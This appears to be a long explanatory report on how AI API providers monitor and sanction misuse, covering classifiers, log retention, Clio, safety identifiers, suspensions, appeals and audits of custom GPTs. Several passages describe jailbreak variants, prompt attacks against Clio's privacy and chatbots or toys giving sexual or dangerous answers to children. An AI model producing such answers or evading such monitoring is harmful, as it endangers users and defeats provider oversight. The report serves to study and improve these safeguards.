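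If a biology classifier refuses 0.05% of all requests, or one in 2,000, its mistakes will not be spread evenly across subjects, because it is unlikely to refuse a question about fractions. If 1% of requests concern biology and all the refusals are mistakes that fall on those requests, one biology request in 20 would be wrongly refused. A company that builds software for laboratories would therefore face a much higher refusal rate than average, which is one reason providers offer special access programmes.

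Requests about hacking are even harder to filter by content alone, because a security specialist checking her employer's software for flaws may send exactly the same request as a criminal who wants to break into it. The provider therefore needs to know who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme vets the people and organisations that apply for access.

### Anthropic's release pause in November 2026

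Anthropic's newer classifiers had a low cost and refusal rate, but the company did not yet consider them good enough for its next models. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quoted him as saying that the classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause had delayed some launches. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

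The article confused this pause with a separate decision to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Its headline describes a six-week delay to address security, which the text treats as a delay to a model's release. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. The release pause has no timetable and lasts until the classifiers improve.

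The pause is consistent with the published figures, which mostly measure what the classifiers cost to run and how often they refuse ordinary users. A classifier can do well on both and still miss too many dangerous requests. The acceptable number of misses also falls as models improve, because each miss gives an attacker more capable help. In the passage CyberScoop quoted, Amodei did not specify the standard or how far short of it the classifiers fell, so a developer waiting to build on a delayed model has little basis for guessing when it will arrive.

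## How does a provider find misuse in an application's traffic over time?

A filter checks one message at a time, so it can miss misuse that only becomes apparent across several messages that each look harmless. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quoted OpenAI's example of somebody who asks about the weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security specialist might ask either question, but together the questions start to look like preparation for a break-in.

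In abuse monitoring, the provider looks for patterns like this in an account's traffic over hours, days or weeks, so it has to keep some record of what the account sent.

### A design from 2020

*Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (Javadi, Cloete and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general design for such monitoring. The paper is about services that recognise faces, transcribe speech or translate text, but most of the design also suits chatbots.

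They pointed out that providers charge by usage and so already keep some record of each request. That is still true. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, AWS and Google all count the tokens, or fragments of text, that go in and out with every request. A provider could use several kinds of data:

- **Metadata** includes the time of a request, its size, the IP address it came from and the computing power it used.
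- **Requests and answers** are the content itself, such as a photograph and the list of faces found in it.
- **By-products** are what the system generates while it works, such as the string of numbers a face recognition service computes to represent a face.
- **Derived data** is what the provider works out from the rest, such as a profile of a customer's normal use.

Language models also produce internal activity as a by-product, which a provider can check for misuse. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier trained on this activity, the same kind of signal that Anthropic's two-stage filter checks first. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the classifier caught 93.1% of the harmful stretches of activity in a test, compared with 72.7% for a language model that read the text.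 It slowed the main model's output by only 0.6% when it ran on an extra processor, so a provider could run it on all traffic. But it could still flag up to one harmless session in 20, so the provider would need a second check before acting against anyone.

Javadi and colleagues used the term "misuse indicators" for criteria that a provider can check against its data. Somebody should look more closely at an application that meets one, though meeting it doesn't prove misuse. The paper's five examples for face and object recognition appear below, each with an innocent explanation that a reviewer would need to rule out.

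| Indicator | Suspected misuse | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Very frequent requests to detect faces | Surveillance of a population | A photo app on New Year's Day |
| Many faces in one image or video | Surveillance of a crowd | A school photographer |
| Many different faces over time | Surveillance of a population | A dating site checking profile pictures |
| Repeated searches for the same person | Tracking an individual | An actor looking for adverts that use his face without permission |
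| Objects on a blacklist, such as placards | Screening of protesters | A newspaper sorting its archive |

The first indicator needs only metadata, and the second needs a count of the faces in each answer. To detect a customer repeatedly searching for one person, the provider may have to store records of the faces themselves, which is itself a small surveillance system. Providers had set some crude limits by 2020. Microsoft capped the rate of face requests, and Amazon wouldn't detect more than 100 faces in an image, although the researchers could not tell whether Amazon set its limit with surveillance in mind.

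Fixed indicators cover only the misuse a provider has foreseen. To find other misuse, Javadi and colleagues suggested comparing each customer's traffic with its own past traffic and with that of other customers. Suppose the homework company has sent 20,000 questions a day about fractions and history for a year, then one night sends 400,000 requests for code that scans computer networks. Someone has probably stolen its API key. But a jump to 60,000 questions in the first week of September is probably due to the start of the school year.

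Neither comparison is foolproof. If someone opens an account to misuse it, the account has no legitimate history to compare against, and comparison with other customers assumes that most of them behave well. Unusual computing use can also be an unreliable sign. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses monitoring for heavy use, such as that needed to search code for security holes, but says it might not stand out from everything else customers do.

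Javadi and colleagues did not build or test their system, so the paper has no thresholds or error rates. It is useful as a list of the options, many of which current systems use.

### How Azure turns flags into a case

In July 2025, Microsoft described how it monitors OpenAI models on Azure. Classifiers first rate requests and answers for harm, as they do for the content filter. The system then scores the customer's pattern of use based on how often harmful content appears, how severe it is, whether the trend is getting worse and whether the behaviour looks intentional.

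Suppose two customers each produce 50 flagged messages in a week. At the homework company, 50 pupils each wrote one sentence about self-harm, while at the other, someone tried 50 versions of the same jailbreak. The second company should get the higher score because Microsoft treats repeated jailbreak attempts as a sign of intent. Microsoft doesn't disclose the weights or the score at which it acts.

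Next, by default, a language model reviews a sample of the suspicious messages to check the system's conclusion. The monitoring system does not store what this model reads. An employee may review the messages if the automated review is unavailable or its result is too uncertain. Human reviewers work on secured computers and need a manager's approval for access. For customers whose Azure service runs in the European Economic Area, these reviewers are also located there. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer.

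### Who reads the logs, and for how long

Google monitors the Gemini API in a similar way. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan for prohibited content, and employees may review a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity". The reviewers can confirm or correct the automated systems' decisions.

Anthropic's short, undated *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes the company's general approach. Violations that cross certain thresholds trigger automatic action or a review. People handle borderline cases and audit the classifiers.

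OpenAI describes human review mainly for special cases, such as images that may show child abuse. Under an older version of OpenAI's rules, authorised employees and specialised outside contractors could see API data, according to Maginative's trade press article *OpenAI Clarifies its Data Privacy Practices for API Users*.

| Service | What can lead to human review | Who reviews | Retention period |
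|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models on Azure | Automated review is unsure or unavailable | Microsoft employees | Up to 30 days, as of 2025 |
| Gemini API | Flagged content or a suspicious project | Google employees | 55 days |
| Most models on Google Cloud | A classifier finds activity that needs investigation | Google employees | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days |
| Most OpenAI models on Bedrock | Automated detection only | Nobody, by default | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days |
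| Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock | A classifier flags the traffic | AWS | All traffic, up to 30 days |
| OpenAI's API | Possible child abuse images; other triggers unclear | Employees and contractors, under older rules | Up to 30 days by default |
| Anthropic's most capable models | Automated systems flag possible harm | A small group of approved reviewers | 30 days, longer if flagged |

Google Cloud may keep a suspicious prompt for 90 days, the longest period in the table, but that doesn't mean it does the most surveillance, because for most models it logs prompts only after a classifier has found a reason to investigate. For models it calls "Advanced AI", Google logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and some customers may be unable to opt out.

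These rules also change often. The limit for flagged prompts on Google Cloud was 30 days in September 2025. AWS said in April 2026 that it did not store Bedrock customers' requests or answers and that no person reviewed them during classification. By June, customers who wanted certain models had to let AWS share data with the model's maker. In July, AWS's *Data retention* called that arrangement "legacy" and introduced a mode in which AWS does the review itself, because some makers require human review as a condition of access. A developer still relying on the April rules could be wrong about who might read a pupil's question.

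Simon (2025) noticed that Microsoft's privacy page no longer mentioned storing prompts for up to 30 days, and asked in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, a thread on Microsoft's forum, whether the policy still applied. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, replied that it did.

### Finding one abusive pupil among thousands

The homework helper sends all its pupils' messages with one API key, so a provider that receives 60 messages in a week about how to hurt a classmate can't tell whether one pupil sent them all or 60 pupils sent one each.

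Safety identifiers are meant to solve this. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers to create each end user's identifier by hashing a username or email address. Hashing uses a formula that always gives the same result for the same input but is hard to reverse. If 57 of the 60 messages carry the same identifier, OpenAI can report that identifier to the company, which can look up the pupil in its own records.

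The code hides the pupil's name, but anyone with a list of email addresses could hash them all and look for a match, unless the developer mixes in a secret value before hashing.

The system also depends on the developer using it properly. The codes don't carry over between OpenAI's APIs, so a company that offers both typed and spoken tutoring has to send the same code through each. If visitors can try the product without logging in, the developer may send a code for the session instead, and an abuser can get a new code by starting a new session. A dishonest developer could also spread one person's requests across many codes or assign the same code to many people, and OpenAI would have no easy way to tell. Safety identifiers therefore do more to protect honest developers from a few bad users than to expose dishonest developers.

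### Clio and the misuse nobody expected

Scores and thresholds work best for kinds of misuse that a provider already knows about. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built to find patterns without specifying them in advance.

Clio first has a language model write a short description of each conversation, leaving out private details. It then converts each description into a string of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. "Help with a Macbeth essay" would be close to "explain a Shakespeare play for school", though they share no important words. The standard k-means algorithm uses these numbers to sort the conversations into groups, and another model reads a sample of descriptions from each group and writes a title and summary. Staff can browse thousands of groups on a map or in a hierarchy.

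Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, the tool discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes summaries that still include private information. Anthropic switches off both protections for safety investigations so that it can find the accounts responsible. Only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. Clio lets them search for misuse without reading every conversation, but if a group looks suspicious, some of them may read the conversations in it.

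Anthropic found several kinds of abuse this way. One large group of conversations came from many accounts asking for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and banned them. Another network of accounts used the same complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play. Investigators also found accounts reselling access to Claude without permission.

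Tamkin and colleagues also used Clio to look for errors in Anthropic's classifiers. These had wrongly flagged people discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures and people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because a CV is full of personal information. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

All of these published examples come from Anthropic's own chatbot. Anthropic also runs Clio on part of its API traffic for safety investigations, excluding some accounts, such as those of trusted organisations with zero data retention, but the paper gives no API results. The evidence that Clio can find misuse is therefore much weaker for third-party applications than for a chatbot.

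Even where Anthropic can use Clio freely, the tool needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it can't find one person who wants help with a single terrible act. It can also make mistakes with sarcasm or slang, and it can't prove that a kind of misuse is absent. Anthropic treats Clio's results as leads and doesn't automatically ban accounts based on a group alone.

The privacy protections in the research version may also be weaker than they look. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on artificial medical conversations and showed that an outsider who planted conversations could sometimes make the summaries reveal another person's illness. Anthropic, which now calls the tool Anthropic Insights, has let three outside institutions run studies with it in a pilot. An audit of the pilot failed to identify any users, but Annamalai and colleagues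 argue that the auditors did not consider an attacker who plants conversations. The pilot included no data from API customers, so it did not put the homework helper's pupils at risk.

### Zero data retention and its replacements

If a customer has zero data retention, automated systems can still check each request as it passes, but they can't compare it with earlier ones. OpenAI offers a similar option called Modified Abuse Monitoring, which also keeps the customer's content out of the abuse logs but lets more of the API's features store data for the customer's own use. On Azure, a customer approved for modified monitoring is exempt from human review, which Microsoft warns may make detection less accurate.

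In June 2026 Anthropic decided that its most capable models were too dangerous for this arrangement. It now keeps requests to these models and their answers for 30 days by default. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company said the decision could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow.

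OpenAI, its main competitor, did not follow. In August it announced a system called Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer stores its own requests and answers, and OpenAI's automated systems analyse them there for patterns. If they find something, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but can't read the messages. Less than two weeks later, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic announced a similar system that it had designed with more than 100 companies, including large banks.

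The data still exists under both systems, so "zero data retention" means only that the provider doesn't hold it. The systems differ most in who handles a warning. OpenAI receives the warning and can decide whether to act, but it can't check for itself whether the warning is a false alarm. A customer that wants to appeal can choose to share the messages. Anthropic sends its warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate.

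Anthropic's arrangement should work well when the customer is the victim, such as a bank that wants to know if a thief has stolen its login details or an employee is building malware. It would work badly if the customer were the abuser, because the warning would go to the culprit. Abuse by the customer is less likely among the banks and large companies that helped design the system than among ordinary API customers, so how well the arrangement works depends greatly on who is eligible.

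While it prepares the new system, Anthropic temporarily lets eligible customers use its Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. On Bedrock, this exemption runs until the end of 2026. The filters that check each request still apply, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, but Anthropic considers this arrangement inadequate for such models.

OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention for a particular customer and model, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe harm. It may then keep messages that its classifiers flag and have people read them.

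### Misuse split between accounts and companies

Logs help only if someone can combine the right ones. Anthropic's retention rule applies to its Fable models on every cloud, but AWS keeps the logs from Bedrock and Google keeps those from its own platform. If someone splits a project between requests sent directly to Anthropic, through AWS and through Google, each company has an incomplete record. AWS said in April that it might share anonymised classifier statistics with model makers. These could reveal a rise in hacking requests, but couldn't link two accounts to the same hacker.

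Intermediaries create the opposite problem, because many customers share an intermediary's account and their normal behaviour can hide one customer's abuse. Safety identifiers would help if the intermediary assigned them honestly.

Someone who opens several accounts and gives each a different piece of the work is the hardest to catch. Clio can connect accounts that are doing similar things, such as generating the same spam. But it might put a question about a software weakness and a question about what security tools can detect in different groups, and if the questions come from different accounts, neither account's history contains both. The provider would need some other link between the accounts, such as a shared payment card or IP address. This is one argument for OpenAI's rule that a person can verify only one account or organisation.

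A provider can also miss a pattern that is spread out over time. If it keeps logs for only 30 days, the early messages of a three-month project will be gone before the project ends, unless the provider flagged them or kept some record of them.

### Legal reasons not to look

Javadi and colleagues argued that EU law gave providers two reasons to avoid monitoring. The first was data protection. A pupil might tell the homework helper that she has diabetes and is fasting for Ramadan. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to information about health and religion, and the researchers thought a provider would probably need the pupil's explicit consent to process it for monitoring. But the provider doesn't know who she is, and can't tell that her message is sensitive until after processing it.

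A provider can't necessarily avoid this by saying that it handles data only on the developer's behalf, a role the GDPR calls "data processor". A post on a Microsoft forum, for instance, cites company documentation that calls Anthropic the data processor for Claude models sold through Microsoft. Javadi and colleagues argued that a provider which monitors for its own purposes, by methods it has chosen, is likely to be a "controller" of that monitoring, with much heavier duties. The problem is smaller for totals such as requests per hour, which are unlikely to count as personal data.

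The second reason was liability. Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive, companies that passively stored other people's content weren't liable for anything illegal in it unless they knew about it and failed to remove it quickly. It was unclear whether AI services qualified for this protection. If they did, they might lose it by actively monitoring, or learn of illegal content that they would then have to act on. The researchers concluded that providers might prefer to "play dumb".

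Later EU law has weakened the liability argument. In 2021, in a YouTube case that was pending when the paper appeared, the EU's Court of Justice held that a platform does not lose its protection from liability merely because it uses technology to detect illegal content. Under a similar principle in the Digital Services Act of 2022, voluntary investigations carried out diligently and in good faith don't by themselves remove the protection, but a company that finds something illegal must still act on it. The Act leaves unclear whether this protection covers AI models, since an answer that the provider's own model has just written is hard to describe as somebody else's stored content.

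The data protection problem has changed much less. In 2023 the Court ruled in a case about Meta that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the stricter rules apply to the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. That ruling supports the researchers' advice to treat large amounts of traffic as sensitive.

A law requiring providers to monitor might let them process sensitive data without consent, because the GDPR allows this for reasons of substantial public interest if a law provides for it with suitable safeguards. There is still no general requirement of that kind, and the Digital Services Act forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor on the services it covers. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, which may help to justify some monitoring, but it explicitly permits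 the use of sensitive data only for detecting and correcting bias.

A provider could reduce the legal risk by keeping fewer logs. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* describes a system that would save logs only when a highly precise check found signs of a specific danger, such as work on a pathogen, but it questions whether even this monitoring would be legally and commercially viable at the necessary scale. Such a system would also discard innocent-looking messages that form part of a larger pattern of misuse.

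Letting customers store the logs may be more promising, though the provider's software would still analyse sensitive messages. The homework company knows who its pupils are and can ask their parents for consent, which OpenAI has no practical way to do.

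## What happens to an application that is flagged?

A provider that finds prohibited requests in the homework helper's traffic can respond with anything from an email to a permanent ban. OpenAI describes its possible responses across several pages, and some of these responses apply only to ChatGPT or to particular dangers. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| OpenAI's action | What happens | Who decides |
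|---|---|---|
| Warning | The account holder gets an email | Often automatic |
| Delayed answer | OpenAI holds back a streamed answer during extra checks, and sends nothing if they fail | Apparently automatic |
| Block on one end user | Later requests with that person's safety identifier fail | A person reviews hacking cases; unclear for biology |
| Limit on a feature | A ChatGPT user can't share a conversation by link | Not specified |
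| Hiding a GPT | The GPT leaves the store, or only its builder can use it | Can be automatic |
| Suspension or closure | The developer loses access to a model or to the whole account | Software and staff, in proportions that vary |
| Report to authorities | OpenAI contacts a child protection body or the police | Staff review the case first |

According to OpenAI's EU report for 2024, software records each account's violations and sends warnings that mention possible termination. If the violations continue, OpenAI may disable one service or close the account. Trained staff have typically judged the individual violations that could lead to closure. The report covers ChatGPT and related services, so it doesn't show whether anyone reads a developer's flagged requests before OpenAI closes an API account.

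OpenAI describes a procedure for its API that currently focuses on biology and chemistry. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, the organisation gets errors and a warning email. If these requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

OpenAI handles hacking differently, and may withdraw access temporarily as soon as suspicious activity passes a threshold. If the developer sends safety identifiers, OpenAI can suspend an individual end user after human review and warnings. Otherwise it may suspend the whole organisation. OpenAI tells developers who need access back "before the 7-day period ends" to contact support. The suspension for hacking therefore seems to last seven days, whereas in biology the seven days seem to be a grace period.

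Anthropic also warns API customers when violations across their entire account pass certain thresholds, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. The homework company could therefore get a warning because many pupils each broke a rule once.

For the Gemini API, Google says it may email the developer to discuss the problem, temporarily limit or suspend use of the API or, as a last resort, permanently close access. On Google's cloud platform, employees may ask the customer to explain flagged prompts. A customer who doesn't fix the problem can lose access to Google's AI platform or its wider cloud services. If the homework company also ran its website on Google's cloud, it could lose the website too.

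Many reports to authorities concern child abuse images. When OpenAI's software detects a possible abuse image on its consumer services, a moderator checks it, and OpenAI reports illegal material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States. According to its *System Trust and Reporting*, Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from matching files against known images.

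OpenAI also notifies the police when ChatGPT conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others, according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). The police would probably need the homework helper's developer to identify the child.

### Who finds out

Developers normally learn by email that their application has been flagged. An OpenAI help page tells account holders to check the notice for the reason and next steps, but OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the company "may" notify people with details and reasons.

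The pupils rely on the developer to tell them what has happened, so a pupil might never learn that she was suspected of anything. If OpenAI blocks a pupil's code, the developer's server receives an "identifier blocked" error, and the developer decides what to show the pupil. When answers are delayed, OpenAI suggests showing a loading spinner.

She might also have no way to get the block lifted, because OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. If the block was a mistake, the homework company could give her a new identifier, but this is much like letting a banned user open a new account, which OpenAI asks developers to prevent.

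People who report an application may not learn the result either. OpenAI says it will tell them "as appropriate" whether it took action, so it can choose not to tell them.

### Appeals and reasons

OpenAI puts an appeal link in its emails about warnings, suspensions and closures. It asks developers to explain their account activity and give the dates of any suspected unauthorised access. These details matter because someone using a stolen API key can make an innocent developer appear to have broken the rules. If OpenAI hides a GPT, the builder can remove the problem or appeal inside ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*.

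A customer banned by Anthropic must log in with the banned account to reach the appeal form. Members of an organisation that Anthropic has paused can click a button to request a review. Anthropic warns that its replies are currently slower than normal. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, but it doesn't give separate figures for API developers and chatbot users.

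Contracts give developers little right to an explanation. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic can end the contract over a serious breach only after giving 30 days' notice that describes the breach, and the customer can use that time to fix it. But Anthropic can suspend access as soon as it reasonably believes that the customer, or any of the customer's users, is violating its usage policy. It promises to make reasonable efforts to give written notice of a suspension, but not to give reasons, and it accepts no liability for the customer's losses. A suspended developer can't use Claude even if the contract is still in force, so the 30-day notice period offers much less protection than it seems to.

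The developer can dispute the suspension, but either side may have to wait 45 days before going to arbitration. A small company whose only product is offline may not survive that long. EU law requires some online services to give reasons for a suspension, whatever their contracts say, though it is unclear how far this applies to APIs.

Some developers say they have used Google's appeal process without success. In the forum thread *Gemini Access Blocked for "Policy Violation"*, one wrote that Google had promised a response within two business days but had not replied after more than two weeks. The account's basic support plan covered only billing, so the developer couldn't open a technical support ticket.

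In another thread, *Gemini API - Negative experience*, a developer appealed and was told that the project would stay closed because of "egregious/multiple violations". Google had not said which rules the developer had broken. These accounts are one-sided, and both developers may have done something wrong. But a developer who doesn't know which rule is at issue can't fix the problem or write a useful appeal.

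### The suspension of a talking bear's maker

In November 2025, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, a Singapore company that makes a talking teddy bear called Kumma. The bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though its owner could choose another model through a web portal.

The suspension followed *Toyland Report 2025* (2025), for which the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, tested AI toys. Kumma explained sexual fetishes in detail and once asked the tester, whom it was supposed to treat as a child, which would be the most fun to explore. It also gave advice on finding knives, pills and matches. But Landymore reports in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* that this advice came up in tests with a model from another company, Mistral. OpenAI's logs would not have contained those conversations.

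PIRG published its report on 13 November. The next day it announced that OpenAI had suspended the developer, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). FoloToy had first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but Futurism reported that the company then stopped selling all its toys and began a safety audit.

OpenAI gave its fullest explanation to the American broadcaster NPR. *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (Veltman, 2025) quotes a spokesperson who said OpenAI had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, which forbid using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise minors. The spokesperson added that OpenAI monitors developers and enforces these rules, but did not mention any earlier flag or warning. The public therefore does not know whether OpenAI's own monitoring had found anything before PIRG did.

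The timing suggests that the report prompted the suspension, but the classifiers may not have failed, since there may have been little for them to catch. PIRG's researchers acknowledged that children were unlikely to use the word "kink" or ask follow-up questions as an adult would. Much of the worst traffic may have come from PIRG's own tests. If so, OpenAI could have monitored the bear's traffic for months without learning how the bear would respond to a child who did ask.

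### Did FoloToy get its access back?

FoloToy resumed sales later that month, after what it called a "full week" of review and testing. Its portal now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and Landymore concluded that the suspension seemed to be over. Neither company answered his questions. AFP, citing FoloToy's website, reported that the bear now used Coze, a chatbot platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

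In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, although FoloToy still claimed to offer GPT-5.1. Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, suggested that the claim might be false, that FoloToy might have opened an account under another name, or that it might be using one of the models OpenAI lets anyone download. GPT-5.1 is not downloadable, so the last explanation would also make FoloToy's claim false. FoloToy could also have bought access through another company. The best evidence suggests that OpenAI did not officially restore access, but nobody outside the companies has shown that OpenAI's models stopped reaching the toys.

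A new account would not have been hard to get. When PIRG tried signing up as a developer, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked about the intended use and whether the product was for minors. PIRG then built simulated teddy bears on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

OpenAI has also had trouble working out whether a toymaker is its customer. A December 2025 article, *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, reports that when asked about another toy company, Alilo, OpenAI said it had no direct relationship with the company and had seen no API activity from its domain, but was investigating whether Alilo was using its API.

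Stan (2026), in *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds*, reported on a plush toy for three-year-olds that answered a question about sex with a message about self-harm. Nobody could find out who made the toy. A shop can remove such a toy without knowing which model it uses. Amazon has begun pulling many AI toys from its store and is introducing safety checks for new ones, according to Ulanoff (2026), in *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*.

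In February 2026, US Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the toymaker FoloToy to ask why its safeguards had failed and how it had changed them (Office of Senator Blackburn, 2026).

### The people who depend on an application

A suspension can quickly disrupt people who did nothing wrong. When Anthropic suspended a company called Belo in April 2026, more than 60 accounts stopped working at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026). Belo's employees lost their conversation histories and the connections between Claude and their other software. Anthropic's email cited a usage policy violation but gave no details, and the only way to appeal was an online form.

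Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, complained publicly, and the company regained access after 15 hours. The only apparent explanation was that the suspension had been a false positive. It isn't clear whether the publicity sped up the decision to restore access.

Belo's employees were using Claude for their own work, but suspending a developer also cuts off its customers. Pupils might manage without the homework helper for an evening, but a clinic would have a more serious problem if its record-keeping software stopped halfway through the day, even if the developer still had all the patients' records.

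A developer can limit the disruption from a suspension by having a second model ready. FoloToy already offered several models, which probably helped it return to the market quickly. But models differ in what they refuse and how closely they follow instructions, so the developer of a children's product needs to test it again after switching. A homework company that rushed the switch could end up with a less safe product than the one the provider had suspended.

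### Notice or immediate action

A notice period gives an honest developer time to find the pupil responsible, repair a faulty safeguard or challenge a mistake before anyone loses access, but it also lets a dishonest developer finish what they were doing and open another account. OpenAI therefore aims to revoke access immediately when it finds that someone has committed a bannable offence on ChatGPT. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

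The risk of giving a developer notice depends on whether the provider can block the dangerous requests in the meantime. Under its biology procedure, OpenAI returns errors as well as sending a warning, so the developer doesn't get seven days of help with a pathogen. But this works only if the classifier recognises the requests.

Immediate suspension makes more sense when the product itself is the problem. OpenAI could not have fixed Kumma by blocking one end user, since any child with the bear might have had the same conversation, and disabling a teddy bear's speech does little harm. Belo had a much stronger case for a warning first. Anthropic hasn't disclosed what its system flagged, but unless the activity looked very dangerous, an employee could have contacted Belo before stopping 60 people's work.

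A person should approve any suspension of software that a clinic relies on, and the provider should give notice unless waiting would put somebody in danger. Google's list of steps for the Gemini API, which starts with an email and ends with closure, would suit most other developers. But Google says only that it "may" take these steps, so a developer can't count on getting the email first.

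## How often does the monitoring miss violations or punish permitted use?

Outsiders cannot measure how often a provider's monitoring goes wrong across its real traffic, but they can send test questions to applications, run labelled text through moderation tools, report harmful answers, and collect complaints from people who have lost their accounts. Each method has revealed errors, and OpenAI has admitted some of those errors.

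### Custom GPTs that break the rules

A study led by the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid tested 782 GPTs from OpenAI's store and found that 58.7% gave at least one answer that violated OpenAI's policies (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Safer Chatbots*).

The researchers found GPTs by searching the store for words connected with three of OpenAI's rules, so the sample was not random. The search terms included "girlfriend" and "relationship" for the ban on GPTs dedicated to romantic companionship, "homework" and "exam" for the ban on academic dishonesty, and "hacking" and "coding" for the rule against compromising other people's privacy. The searches produced 821 GPTs, but the researchers excluded 39 because they had no description or the test failed.

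OpenAI's GPT-4o model read each GPT's title and description and wrote five questions directly requesting something prohibited. A program typed the questions into ChatGPT's website. GPT-4o then judged the answers against the researchers' longer, more specific version of OpenAI's rules. A GPT counted as a violator if any answer broke these rules.

The violation rate varied widely by subject, from 98.0% for romantic GPTs to about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for those found with the cybersecurity terms. The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of subjects in the sample, and including more coding assistants would have lowered it. The OECD's *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds*, an AI-generated summary in its database of AI incidents, omits the search terms and gives 58.7% as the rate for custom ChatGPT assistants in general.

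GPT-4o seems to have judged answers fairly well, agreeing with a researcher's hand labels on 39 of 40. But this was a small test, and even a low error rate matters when one answer marked as a violation is enough to flag a GPT. If GPT-4o wrongly marked 2% of acceptable answers, it would flag almost 10% of compliant GPTs. The low violation rate for cybersecurity GPTs suggests that such errors were uncommon, at least in that category. Three researchers mostly agreed about answers to direct questions, but on indirect ones they agreed little more than chance would predict, so the team left those questions out of the main test.

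Rodriguez and colleagues regard their rates as a lower bound, because real conversations are longer and more varied than five blunt questions. That is reasonable for the GPTs they tested, but the rate for the whole store could be lower than 58.7%.

### The model's share of the blame

The researchers put 688 of the 782 sets of questions to ordinary ChatGPT to find out whether the developers' instructions had caused the violations. GPT-4 got the same verdict as the custom GPTs on 93% of the sets. It failed on 348 (91%) of the 382 sets that the custom GPTs had failed, and on 14 that they had passed. The custom GPTs failed 55.5% of the time and GPT-4 failed 52.6%, so customisation added only about three percentage points. The results for GPT-4o were almost identical.

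This comparison is fairest in the academic category. One popular GPT, advertised for searching and summarising documents, wrote a complete university essay on request, which its developer probably never intended. A homework helper built on the same model might well have done the same, unless its developer had firmly instructed it to give hints instead.

For romantic GPTs, the comparison with ordinary models understates developers' responsibility. OpenAI prohibited GPTs "dedicated to" romantic companionship, so a developer who published an AI girlfriend broke the rule even if ordinary ChatGPT would give the same affectionate answers when asked. Some of these GPTs also linked to similar chatbots elsewhere, which the ordinary models' answers did not.

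Rodriguez and colleagues emailed their evidence to OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI replied that it was interested and directed them to a public form that required a separate report for each GPT, which was impractical for so many. After another two weeks, seven of the reported GPTs were no longer in the store. The whole evaluation had cost $10.06 in model fees, just over a cent per GPT, so expense should not stop OpenAI from testing every GPT this way.

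*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) had already reported that a search for "girlfriend" returned several romantic GPTs despite the ban. OpenAI's review before publication had evidently missed or tolerated GPTs whose names made their purpose clear.

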